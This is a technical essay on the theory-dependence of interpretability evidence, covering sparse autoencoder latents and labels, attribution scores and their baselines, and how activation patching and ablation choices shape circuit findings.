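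Churchland used his caloric perceivers to make this point. He held that people really observe a property only if it exists and their senses respond to it reliably. A frozen autoencoder responds consistently, but that is no evidence that the feature exists. Churchland also borrowed the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's distinction between questions asked within a framework and questions about the framework. Running the program can show whether a latent was active on a certain word, which is a question within the framework, but it can't show whether the dictionary's categories are the network's own, which is a question about the framework.

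Fodor replied that judgments of caloric pressure are neutral as perceptual judgments, though not as judgments about caloric. Similarly, latent values are neutral as outputs of a particular program, though not as claims about the network's features. This neutrality is useful. Suppose two researchers accept the same dictionary but disagree about whether a latent that responds to Einstein in English text also responds to him in French. One predicts that the latent's value will be zero on French text about Einstein, and the other predicts a positive value. Measuring the value can settle their disagreement because neither disputes the assumptions behind the measurement.

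Fodor's wider defence applies less well to sparse autoencoders. He could say that scientists seldom dispute the assumptions built into vision, but interpretability researchers often dispute the assumptions behind a sparse autoencoder.

An instrument built on a theory can still produce evidence against it. Sharkey and colleagues describe a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents. With these substituted, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. Another study found that a simple linear formula could predict much of the reconstruction error from the activation, so the error was not just random noise. The weekday circle is a more striking case, because a tool built on the assumption that features are one-dimensional helped reveal one that needs two dimensions. Leask and colleagues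 note that a group of latents in a GPT-2 autoencoder traced out a cycle when they reconstructed the names of the days.

This resembles Fodor's suggestion that people can correct a perceptual bias by using observations that the bias doesn't affect. Here those observations are the raw activations and the model's own predictions. A large reconstruction error does not refute the theory by itself, since a defender can blame the training or ask for a bigger dictionary. But there is a limit to how far a bigger dictionary can help the theory, because a dictionary with one latent for every activation it was trained on would reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining anything.

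### From a value to a label to a circuit

The Einstein latent shows what each later step adds. Suppose its value is 6 at some word. This number already depends on the activation and on the autoencoder's design, size and training text. For example, according to Sharkey and colleagues, autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining text generally have no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on text in chat format do.

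Leask and colleagues labeled the latent by showing GPT-4o-mini passages on which the latent was active to varying degrees and asking for a description. The label adds a claim about what the latent represents. In Williams and colleagues' terms, the latent's direction is a *vehicle* and the label gives its *content*. A set of examples rarely determines the content, because a latent that is active on pictures of cats might represent cats or anything cat-shaped.

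The choice of passages can also change the label. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on the language model BERT in which people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. They add that strongly activating examples often suggest a plausible meaning even for an arbitrarily chosen direction.

Labels can also be incomplete. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes its title from one example. Someone who saw only the passages about coffee would have no reason to suspect that spelling might matter. The label "Einstein" may be incomplete too, since one of the parts that the meta-SAE found was for words starting with a capital E.

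Researchers usually test a label by using it to predict where the latent will be active in new text. Joshi and colleagues argue that success shows only that the description distinguishes activating from non-activating text, and note that scores on this test can be high even for random structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set three conditions for saying that an activation represents something. The activation must carry information about that thing, the network must use that information, and changing the activation must be able to make the network mistake one input for another. Predicting where a latent will be active provides evidence only for the first condition.

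Automated labelling makes it harder to distinguish reading from interpretation by whether observers agree. If everyone uses the same labelling model, prompt and passages, and the model always picks its most probable token, they should all get the same label, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding. The label would then depend no more on the observer than the activation value does, but it would still be an interpretation because it is a claim about what the value means.

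In a circuit diagram, the latent becomes a node, perhaps with one arrow from the word "relativity" and another to the answer "physicist". These arrows add a causal claim, and the person drawing them has to choose the prompts, a measure of influence, and how strong an influence must be to include it. Some diagrams also include "error nodes", which represent whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. If these carry much of the effect, the labelled nodes explain only part of the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues observe that ablating a circuit can show that it affects the model's behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that the behaviour arises only there.

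The diagram also depends on the dictionary used to make it. With a smaller dictionary, it might have separate nodes for scientists, famous people and German in place of the Einstein node. Two researchers could therefore draw different circuits for the same behaviour even if they agreed on every raw activation.

### Two levels or a scale

Computing a number is different from saying what it means, as the two-level picture holds, but the picture is wrong to place all the theory in the interpretation. A latent's value is a reading, yet it rests on considerably more assumptions about networks than the activation it was computed from.

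A scale of theory-dependence fits the Einstein case better. The feature's activation value presupposes the learned dictionary. The label presupposes that value and adds a claim about what the feature represents, and the circuit description adds causal claims. Each step keeps the assumptions of the one before, so it is open to at least as many objections.

But the ordering holds only within a chain like this one. Suppose a researcher removes one attention head and reports that the model no longer answers "Rome". The two-level picture would place this causal claim near the top, but accepting it requires no assumptions about sparsity or dictionaries. Someone who rejects the theory behind sparse autoencoders can accept it and still refuse to treat an unlabelled latent's value as the strength of a feature. For a given dispute, listing the assumptions behind each result is therefore more useful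 than ranking all results on one scale.

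## Attribution scores and the choice of baseline

Attribution scores, unlike latent values, require no learned dictionary. A researcher needs the network and a rule for what counts as a contribution. Most rules also need a baseline, a reference input or value to compare the actual one with. Changing the baseline can reverse the ranking of two input features even when the network and the input stay the same.

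### Four scores for one function

Suppose a network multiplies its two inputs, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂. The input (2, 3) gives the output 6, and a researcher wants to know how much each input contributed.

The *gradient* is the slope of the output with respect to each input:

∂f/∂xᵢ

The slope for x₁ is x₂, and the slope for x₂ is x₁, so the gradient at (2, 3) is (3, 2). Raising x₁ by 0.01 would raise the output by 0.03. The gradient needs no baseline, but it describes only small changes. Where a network's output has levelled off, the gradient can be close to zero even for inputs the network depends on heavily.

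*Gradient times input* multiplies each slope by the value of the input:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

This gives (6, 6). The scores add up to 12, twice the output, so they can't be shares of it.

*Integrated gradients* is a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It follows a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x, averages each slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that input moved:

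IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

- From the baseline (0, 0), the line passes through the points (2α, 3α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The slope for x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5, and x₁ moved by 2, so its score is 3. The slope for x₂ averages 1, and x₂ moved by 3, so its score is also 3.
- From the baseline (1, 0), the line passes through (1 + α, 3α). The slope for x₁ again averages 1.5, but x₁ moved by only 1, so its score is 1.5. The slope for x₂ averages 1.5, and x₂ moved by 3, so its score is 4.5.

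The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a network with n inputs, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S runs over every set of inputs that excludes i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the output when only those inputs are present. With two inputs, the formula averages over the two orders in which they can be added. If absent inputs take their values from the baseline (1, 0), adding x₁ first leaves the output at 0, while adding it second raises the output from 3 to 6. The average contribution of x₁ is therefore 1.5, which leaves 4.5 for x₂.

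| Method | Baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | None stated | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values | (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values | (1, 0) | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values | (0, 1) | 4 | 2 |

The last two rows rank the inputs in opposite orders. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that for most deep networks one can choose a baseline with an output near zero. This condition does not determine which baseline to use here, because all three have an output of exactly zero.

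Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on this function, but they can differ on others even with the same baseline. For x₁x₂² at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes a third of the output to x₁, while the Shapley value attributes half.

Shapley values also depend on how an absent input is defined. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compares two common definitions. One replaces the absent input with a reference value, and the other averages over its likely values given the inputs that are present. The definitions agree only if the inputs are independent. For example, suppose a network outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two are always equal in the data and average zero. At (2, 2), the first definition, with a reference value of 0, gives scores of 2 and 0. The second gives 1 and 1, because either input is enough to determine the output.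 The first describes what the network computes, while the second also reflects which inputs carry the same information.

### Moving the zero point

Rotating the axes of an activation can change its coordinates without changing the network's predictions, and moving the zero point of an input can likewise change attribution scores. Suppose a network computes x₁x₂, and an engineer adds 1 to every recorded value of x₁ and makes the network subtract 1 before multiplying. The function becomes (z₁ − 1)z₂, and the old input (2, 3) becomes (3, 3). The output is still 6 and the gradient is still (3, 2), but gradient times input changes from (6, 6) to (9, 6), and integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) changes from (3, 3) to (4.5, 1.5).

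In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues tested attribution methods for image classifiers by adding a constant to the inputs and adjusting the network to cancel it. They treated any change in the scores as a failure of the method.

A defender of integrated gradients can answer that (0, 0) no longer describes the same state after the shift. If the baseline moves to (1, 0) along with the data, the scores return to (3, 3). Reporting a baseline of zero therefore isn't enough without explaining what zero stands for. Gradient times input has no stated baseline to move, and its scores depend on where the scale starts.

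### Missing pixels

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) used Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, to study the problem. Researchers often use a black image as the baseline. A black pixel then has a score of zero, because it doesn't differ from the baseline, even if it belongs to the object in the picture. Integrated gradients therefore did not highlight the black parts of a killer whale. Similarly, in medical data, a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal but would get a score of zero if the baseline were zero.

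Alternatives to a single-colour baseline also have problems. The image farthest from the original has no pixels in common with it but still contains much information about it, so it represents absence poorly. A blurred copy gives higher scores to pixels that differ from their neighbours. Averaging over many training images avoids relying on a single arbitrary colour, but the researcher still has to choose the set of images.

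Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines by removing the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images and measuring how far the network's score for the correct class fell. They did not find a best baseline. Random noise and training images did well, and the blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them. The test depends on how a missing pixel is defined, so the result may favour the baseline that uses the same definition.

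People also cannot reliably choose between attribution maps by eye. In one altered set of handwritten digits, the brightness of a corner of the image indicated the correct answer. The output of a simple edge detector traced the digit and looked like a sensible explanation, but the network relied on the corner. Attribution with training images as the baseline highlighted that corner.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that depends less on what people expect to see. They compared the scores for a trained network with those for a network with random weights. If the two look alike, the scores may reflect the image rather than anything the network has learned. Some popular methods failed this test. Sturmfels and colleagues caution that the test isn't conclusive. They added noise to images of digits so that the noise's brightness encoded the answer, and the maps of the scores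 then looked the same for a trained and an untrained network.

*Contrast-CAT* (2025) applies a related check to transformers that classify text. If a method explains the network's choice, it should rank the words differently for different classes. Three methods, including one that uses raw attention weights, gave almost the same ranking for every class. Checks like these can rule out a method, but they can't show which baseline to use with the methods that pass.

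### How practitioners choose between conflicting scores

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all said raw scores from different methods were not comparable, but they still expected methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, in what order and in which direction.

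The team then compared six methods on four datasets. Three were gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The others were SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input; KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values; and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered inputs. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10 percent of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked image segments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, was 0.001.

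On data about criminal defendants, some of the disagreement had a pattern. Gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Judging by their formulas, the pairs may disagree because they measure different things. Gradients and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in the input, while the other two methods also multiply by the input's value or its distance from a baseline. An input can have a steep slope and a small value, so the two pairs can rank it differently.

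A second study asked 25 researchers and engineers which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67 percent of the disagreements involving it, compared with 7 percent for gradient times input. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fits the model.

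Choosing a method by intuition is the most damaging of these habits for neutrality. If someone expects prior convictions to drive a prediction and picks the method that ranks them first, they have used their theory to select the evidence, even though each method gives the same scores no matter who runs it.

### What a score reveals about nearby inputs

People often use attribution scores to predict what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large class of methods, the scores alone may be no better for this than guessing. The theorem has three conditions:

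1. The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a network simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function.
2. The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about.
3. The set of possible networks is rich enough to include ones that behave in any of the ways under consideration near the input and are piecewise linear, or made of straight segments, farther away. Networks with ReLU units of moderate size can do this.

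Integrated gradients and SHAP (the family of methods based on Shapley values) meet the first condition. Under all three conditions, the guaranteed true positive rate of any test that uses only the scores is no higher than its worst-case false positive rate, so the test is guaranteed to do no better than a coin toss.

Two networks with a single input can give that input the same attribution score even though they respond differently to small changes in it. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2. The first network outputs t for an input t. The second outputs 3t up to t = 1 and 4 − t after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so completeness gives the input a score of 2 in both. Yet raising the input slightly would raise the first network's output and lower the second's. The score depends on the total change from the baseline, not on the slope at the input, which is what the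 user is asking about.

The mistake has practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials whose authors took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. A score of zero doesn't always mean there is no effect, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out.

They also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used each method to determine whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. With integrated gradients, a baseline of zeros generally did worse than one that set every input to its minimum. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat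 guessing on images.

Despite the theorem, scores can be informative about some networks. If a network is known to be linear, for example, all the common methods describe it correctly. Gradients also answer the question reliably for small enough changes. A researcher can always change the input and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten inputs, assuming a limit on how steep the function can be, about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity more than 90 percent of the time with no false alarms.

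The theorem would apply even to two complete and linear methods that always agreed with each other, so it does not show that methods must disagree, although Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that they must. Agreement between methods is therefore not enough to show that their scores answer the user's question.

### Removing words from a prompt

The classic studies used small classifiers and image networks. In language models, it is even less clear what an absent input would be, because there is no blank word. *TabSHAP* (2026) notes that deleting the token "5" from "Age: 50" leaves a prompt about a newborn, so its method removes the whole field instead. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four possible baselines for a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa: a vector of zeros, the vectors for the special mask token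 and the padding token, and the average of all the token vectors.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that the right baseline depends on how the model was trained. The model in that study learned to fill in masked tokens at every position, so the mask came to represent a lack of information. Most language models learn only to predict the next token. They never learn to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information, so these are unfamiliar inputs.

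*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask token and claims that this removes the word's meaning without introducing an unfamiliar signal. This is plausible for a model trained with mask tokens, but the claim would need separate evidence for a model trained only to predict the next token.

Some researchers use their software's default baseline. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) reports doing so for integrated gradients, using Captum, an open-source attribution library. For a related method, the study replaced every token's ID with 0, and which token 0 represents depends on the model's vocabulary.

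The black-pixel problem recurs inside transformers. *LIG* (2026) applies integrated gradients within each layer, and one of its baselines replaces the vectors at all positions with the vector at the position under study. This baseline makes that position's contribution to itself zero by construction, so the method has to estimate that contribution another way. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds that integrated gradients can assign a token too low a score if the output barely changes along the line from the baseline, even though other changes to the token would alter the prediction.

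If the model samples its answers at random, the value that a Shapley calculation uses for a set of words can change each time the researcher measures it. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that some of the properties that justify Shapley values can fail as a result. Storing the first answer for each set and reusing it keeps the calculation consistent.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) compared gradient-based methods on six language models using the usual test of removing tokens and measuring the effect on predictions. Two of the paper's own new methods beat the established ones in 10 of 12 settings. This is good evidence that the new methods find tokens whose removal affects predictions, but, as with blurred pixels, it covers only one kind of removal.

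Methods that trace an output to training examples, rather than to words in the prompt, show a split similar to the one Krishna and colleagues found. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares 12 of these methods. It finds high agreement within families, such as those based on gradients or on shared words, but not between families, which each define similarity differently.

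### Compared with what?

Scores from two different baselines can both be correct if each is read as answering a contrastive question, one that asks why something happened *rather than* something else. The scores (1.5, 4.5) divide up the change in output between (1, 0) and (2, 3), and the scores (4, 2) divide up the change between (0, 1) and (2, 3). Similarly, in Churchland's example of the lukewarm bucket, the feelings in the two hands no longer conflict once each is taken as a comparison with where that hand has been.

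On this view, having to state a baseline is an advantage because it makes clear what question is being asked. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes this point about models of physical systems, and adds that some baselines make for poor questions. For example, if the baseline is a system's average state, it may be a state the system is never in.

The contrastive reply preserves much of the scores' neutrality. Once researchers state the network, input, baseline and method, the score is a determinate fact that people with opposed theories can all accept. Researchers have to state the method because integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide the same change differently. "Input x₁ has an integrated-gradients score of 1.5 relative to (1, 0)" is then as neutral as a report of what a hook returned. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of such details for every study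 that reports scores.

The reply leaves open which contrast is relevant. Suppose two researchers disagree about whether the network relies more on x₁ or on x₂. Both can accept every row of the table, and each can cite a row in support. To make progress, they have to agree on a reason for preferring one baseline, and the scores don't provide that reason.

The purpose of an explanation sometimes determines which baseline to use. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", comparing "Colosseum" with "Eiffel Tower" helps explain why the model answers "Rome" rather than "Paris". Comparing it with a mask helps explain how the model gets from no particular landmark to "Rome". An engineer investigating why a model confuses landmarks has good reason to use "Eiffel Tower" as the baseline.

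In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied language-model errors by contrasting outputs rather than inputs. They asked which words in the prompt made a model prefer a wrong token to one that would have put it back on track. In one case, the prompt forbade commas, but the small model Qwen3-0.6B preferred a comma to the word "and". According to the attribution scores, the instruction hardly counted against the comma in this model but clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B. In a practical test of the scores, masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to turn a model away from its error.

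Even for this specific purpose, a suitable contrast was often hard to find. Tan and colleagues required that the alternative token lead to a correct answer and that the model score the wrong token clearly higher. They found such pairs for 41 percent of errors in mathematics, but for only 17 to 21 percent of errors in instruction following, coding and agent tasks. Other errors had several plausible alternatives, or none.

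Researchers who disagree about the baseline can still check whether a conclusion holds for every baseline that either side considers reasonable. For the function 10x₁ + x₂ at (2, 3), integrated gradients gives attributions of (20, 3) with the baseline (0, 0) and (10, 3) with (1, 0), so x₁ ranks first both times. If the baseline for x₂ stays at 0, the order reverses only when the baseline for x₁ is within 0.3 of its actual value. For the product x₁x₂, however, the effect of each input depends on the value of the other. Both sides can accept that the inputs interact, but no baseline splits the interaction into separate contributions that they would both have to accept.

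## What the result of a patching or ablation experiment depends on

In a patching or ablation experiment, a researcher changes an activation and measures the effect on the output, without having to divide the output among the inputs. The researcher still has to choose a replacement value for the activation, and this choice can affect the result as much as the choice of baseline affects an attribution score.

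### From three runs to one score

Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared versions of the patching experiment in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. In such an experiment, the clean prompt might be "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in". One of Zhang and Nanda's main measures uses logits, the scores that the unembedding gives to each token.

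1. In the clean run, the researcher stores the activations and subtracts the logit of "Rome" from the logit of "Paris". Say the difference is 4.
2. In the corrupted run, the model favours "Rome", and the difference is −4.
3. In the patched run, the researcher uses the corrupted prompt again but inserts one stored activation from the clean run. The difference is now 2.

The score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

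(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result.

The number that a patching or ablation experiment produces depends on many decisions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six for experiments on circuits: how finely to divide the network, whether to change a whole component or one connection between two components (an edge), what value to insert, at which tokens, in which direction to patch, and whether to change the circuit or everything outside it. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same choices. Researchers must also choose the output metric.

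### Restoring one part or corrupting one part

The example above restores a clean activation in a corrupted run, which is called denoising. The reverse, noising, inserts a corrupted activation into a clean run. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use logic gates to show that the two methods can give different results. Suppose the output depends on two parts, A and B, which are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run.

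| Run | (A, B) | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A restored | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, with A corrupted | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Restoring either A or B alone rescues the OR gate but not the AND gate, while corrupting either one alone breaks the AND gate but not the OR gate. A researcher who only restores parts will therefore miss both inputs of an AND gate, and one who only corrupts them will miss both inputs of an OR gate.

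The last two rows have identical outputs, but the experiments lead to opposite conclusions about A because one compares that output with the corrupted run and the other with the clean run. Two researchers who disagree about whether A and B work together or duplicate each other can settle the question by running the experiment in both directions. Running it in only one direction could make A look irrelevant.

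The result also depends on the order of the layers. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. Restoring only the head doesn't repair it, because the word "Peace" is still corrupted. Restoring only the neuron does, because its value from the clean run already reflects what the earlier parts of the model did. A perfect score for the neuron therefore doesn't mean that it produces the behaviour by itself.

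### Choosing the corrupted prompt and the metric

Much of the evidence about protocols comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). A model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to" and should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small in 2022, and other researchers have since tested that circuit repeatedly.

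A patch can reveal only components that handle a difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of one prompt about which country Angela Merkel leads and another about which country Joe Biden leads. Patching between them will not find the components that make the answer a country, because those components do the same thing in both runs.

Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" either by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding random noise to its vector. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. The two methods detected different sets of heads, and both missed most of the three "name movers", which copy the answer to the output. When Zhang and Nanda instead corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", almost every version of the experiment found all three. On prompts about facts, the peak effect in the middle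 feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that each way of producing the corrupted run can yield a different circuit for the same model and task.

The choice of metric can determine whether an experiment detects a component. Head 11.10 in the IOI circuit makes the right answer less likely. After Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John", the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so patching could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. A head needed an average effect below −0.027 to count as detected, and 11.10 scored −0.022. The logit difference has no such floor, and they did detect the head when they used that metric.

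Probabilities also distort the size of effects. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability from 27 to 73 percent, or from 0.1 to 0.7 percent, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can give a high score to a patch that restores nothing. In the Colosseum example, a patch that scrambled the model, leaving it with no preference between "Paris" and "Rome", would move the difference from −4 to 0 and score 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise computing several metrics, and they trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

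### What to put in place of a removed component

Ablation replaces a component's activation with another value, and zero is the simplest choice. Suppose a component always outputs either 9 or 11, and later layers respond to its output minus 10. They normally receive a signal of −1 or 1. Setting the component to zero sends them −10, ten times stronger than any signal they normally receive, while setting it to its average of 10 sends them no signal.

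In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Ablation *deletes* information that the component carried about the prompt, and it can also *spoof* later layers by giving them false or contradictory information. To reduce spoofing, they use training to find the constant replacement value that does the least damage across a set of prompts, which they call optimal ablation.

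Li and Janson compared the methods on IOI in GPT-2 Small. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 percent as much damage as inserting zeros, 18 percent as much as inserting the activation from another random prompt, and 33 percent as much as inserting the average. All four methods delete everything the component conveys about the prompt, so they attribute the extra damage from the other three to spoofing.

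Optimal ablation chooses its constant to produce the smallest figure, so its low scores are no evidence that it measures importance correctly. Its ranking of components is a more independent check. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with that of counterfactual ablation, which they consider the best earlier method and which takes the replacement from a similar prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both averages and random prompts, and 0.59 for zeros. Researchers using different replacements can therefore get several-fold different estimates of a component's importance while largely agreeing on which components matter more.

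### Testing a whole circuit

To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains, which they call *faithfulness*. For IOI, faithfulness is the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit retains.

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit reproduced 87 percent of the whole model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues retested it with other reasonable protocols and got scores ranging from below 0 to above 100 percent. Scores rose when they ablated individual edges instead of whole components. They fell when the replacement values came from single prompts instead of averages, or when the ablation covered every token position. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, which ablated edges at specific token positions, had a median score well over 100 percent.

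A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether the percentage is computed before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100 percent. Computing a percentage for each prompt gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives lower scores on their data. Scores for single prompts also varied so widely that the circuit was unfaithful on many prompts despite being faithful on average.

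Circuits for other tasks can have even more unusual scores. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 3.48 for a circuit in one small model and 0.07 for a circuit in another, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

Even when researchers know what program a model runs, which circuit is correct can depend on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues showed this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. Their program computes what fraction of the characters so far are x's. One edge in the model carries only the positions of the tokens. Replacing its value with zero destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. If researchers instead use the value from another prompt, nothing changes, because positions are the same in every prompt, and the edge can be left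 out. An earlier study had included this edge in its "ground truth" circuit, and three search algorithms seemed to fail because they did not fully recover that circuit. When Miller and colleagues matched the ground truth to the ablation that the algorithms used, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. A researcher should replace activations with zeros if the IOI circuit is meant to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and with averages if it is meant to cover only the choice between names.

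*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), deals with this by fixing the corrupted prompt for every example. It also tests circuits of many sizes and measures how far faithfulness is from 1 on average, so lower scores are better. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, one search method scored 0.03 with counterfactual ablation, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimal ablation. But the benchmark also uses counterfactual ablation to *test* the circuits, and its designers expected searches that used the same ablation to score best for that reason. The benchmark can show which search method does best under a shared protocol, but not that the protocol is the right one.

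### How much circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, kept the protocol fixed and varied the prompts. In GPT-2 Small, they measured the exact effect of patching each edge on many pairs of prompts for the same task. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half its mean. Because each effect was measured exactly, this variation means that the same edge matters more on some prompts than on others.

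The resulting circuits vary too. Méloux and colleagues resampled their prompts 100 times and searched for a circuit each time with a fast approximate method. They measured the overlap between circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.56, the score for two 25-edge circuits that share 18 edges. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.80.

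Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, the team looked for the circuit that produces a later year when the model completes a sentence about a war that began in, say, 1812. They varied how the search combined scores across prompts and what it inserted in place of ablated activations. One combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave a circuit of 10, with only 3 edges in common, but the two circuits reproduced the full model's answers almost equally well, failing on 19 and 20 percent of prompts.

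Méloux and colleagues note that this instability may arise because several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, or because the search is too noisy to find the best one. Their overlap measure also gives every edge the same weight, so a few important edges could be stable while minor ones vary. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8. Filtering out unstable components seems to help in practice. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), it was among the most effective strategies in a competition based on the MIB benchmark, along with combining several methods.

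### Estimating patches from gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, which takes too long in large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients. If M is the output metric, a is the current activation and δ is the change that the patch would make, then:

exact effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimated effect = δ · ∇M(a)

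The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate. Suppose M(a) = 2a − a². Moving a from 0 to 1 raises M by 1, but the slope at 0 is 2, so the estimate is 2, twice the actual change. Moving a from 1 back to 0 lowers M by 1, but the slope at 1 is 0, so the estimate is 0 and misses the change.

Both errors occur in language models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that estimated effects explained only 27 percent of the variation in the exact effects and tended to be about twice as large. *AtP* (2024) explains that estimates can miss important components when attention is saturated, so that small changes barely affect it, or when positive and negative effects cancel out.

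Several methods can correct this error. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) shows that most of the error comes from the curvature of M, which a second calculation can estimate. In the example above, the correction for curvature is −1, which brings the first estimate of 2 to the exact answer, 1. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components caused 80 percent of the error in a test on GPT-2, so a few exact patches can remove much of it. A third method, also used in integrated gradients, averages the slope at several points between the two activations. In the example, the average slope from 0 to 1 is exactly 1, which also gives the exact answer.

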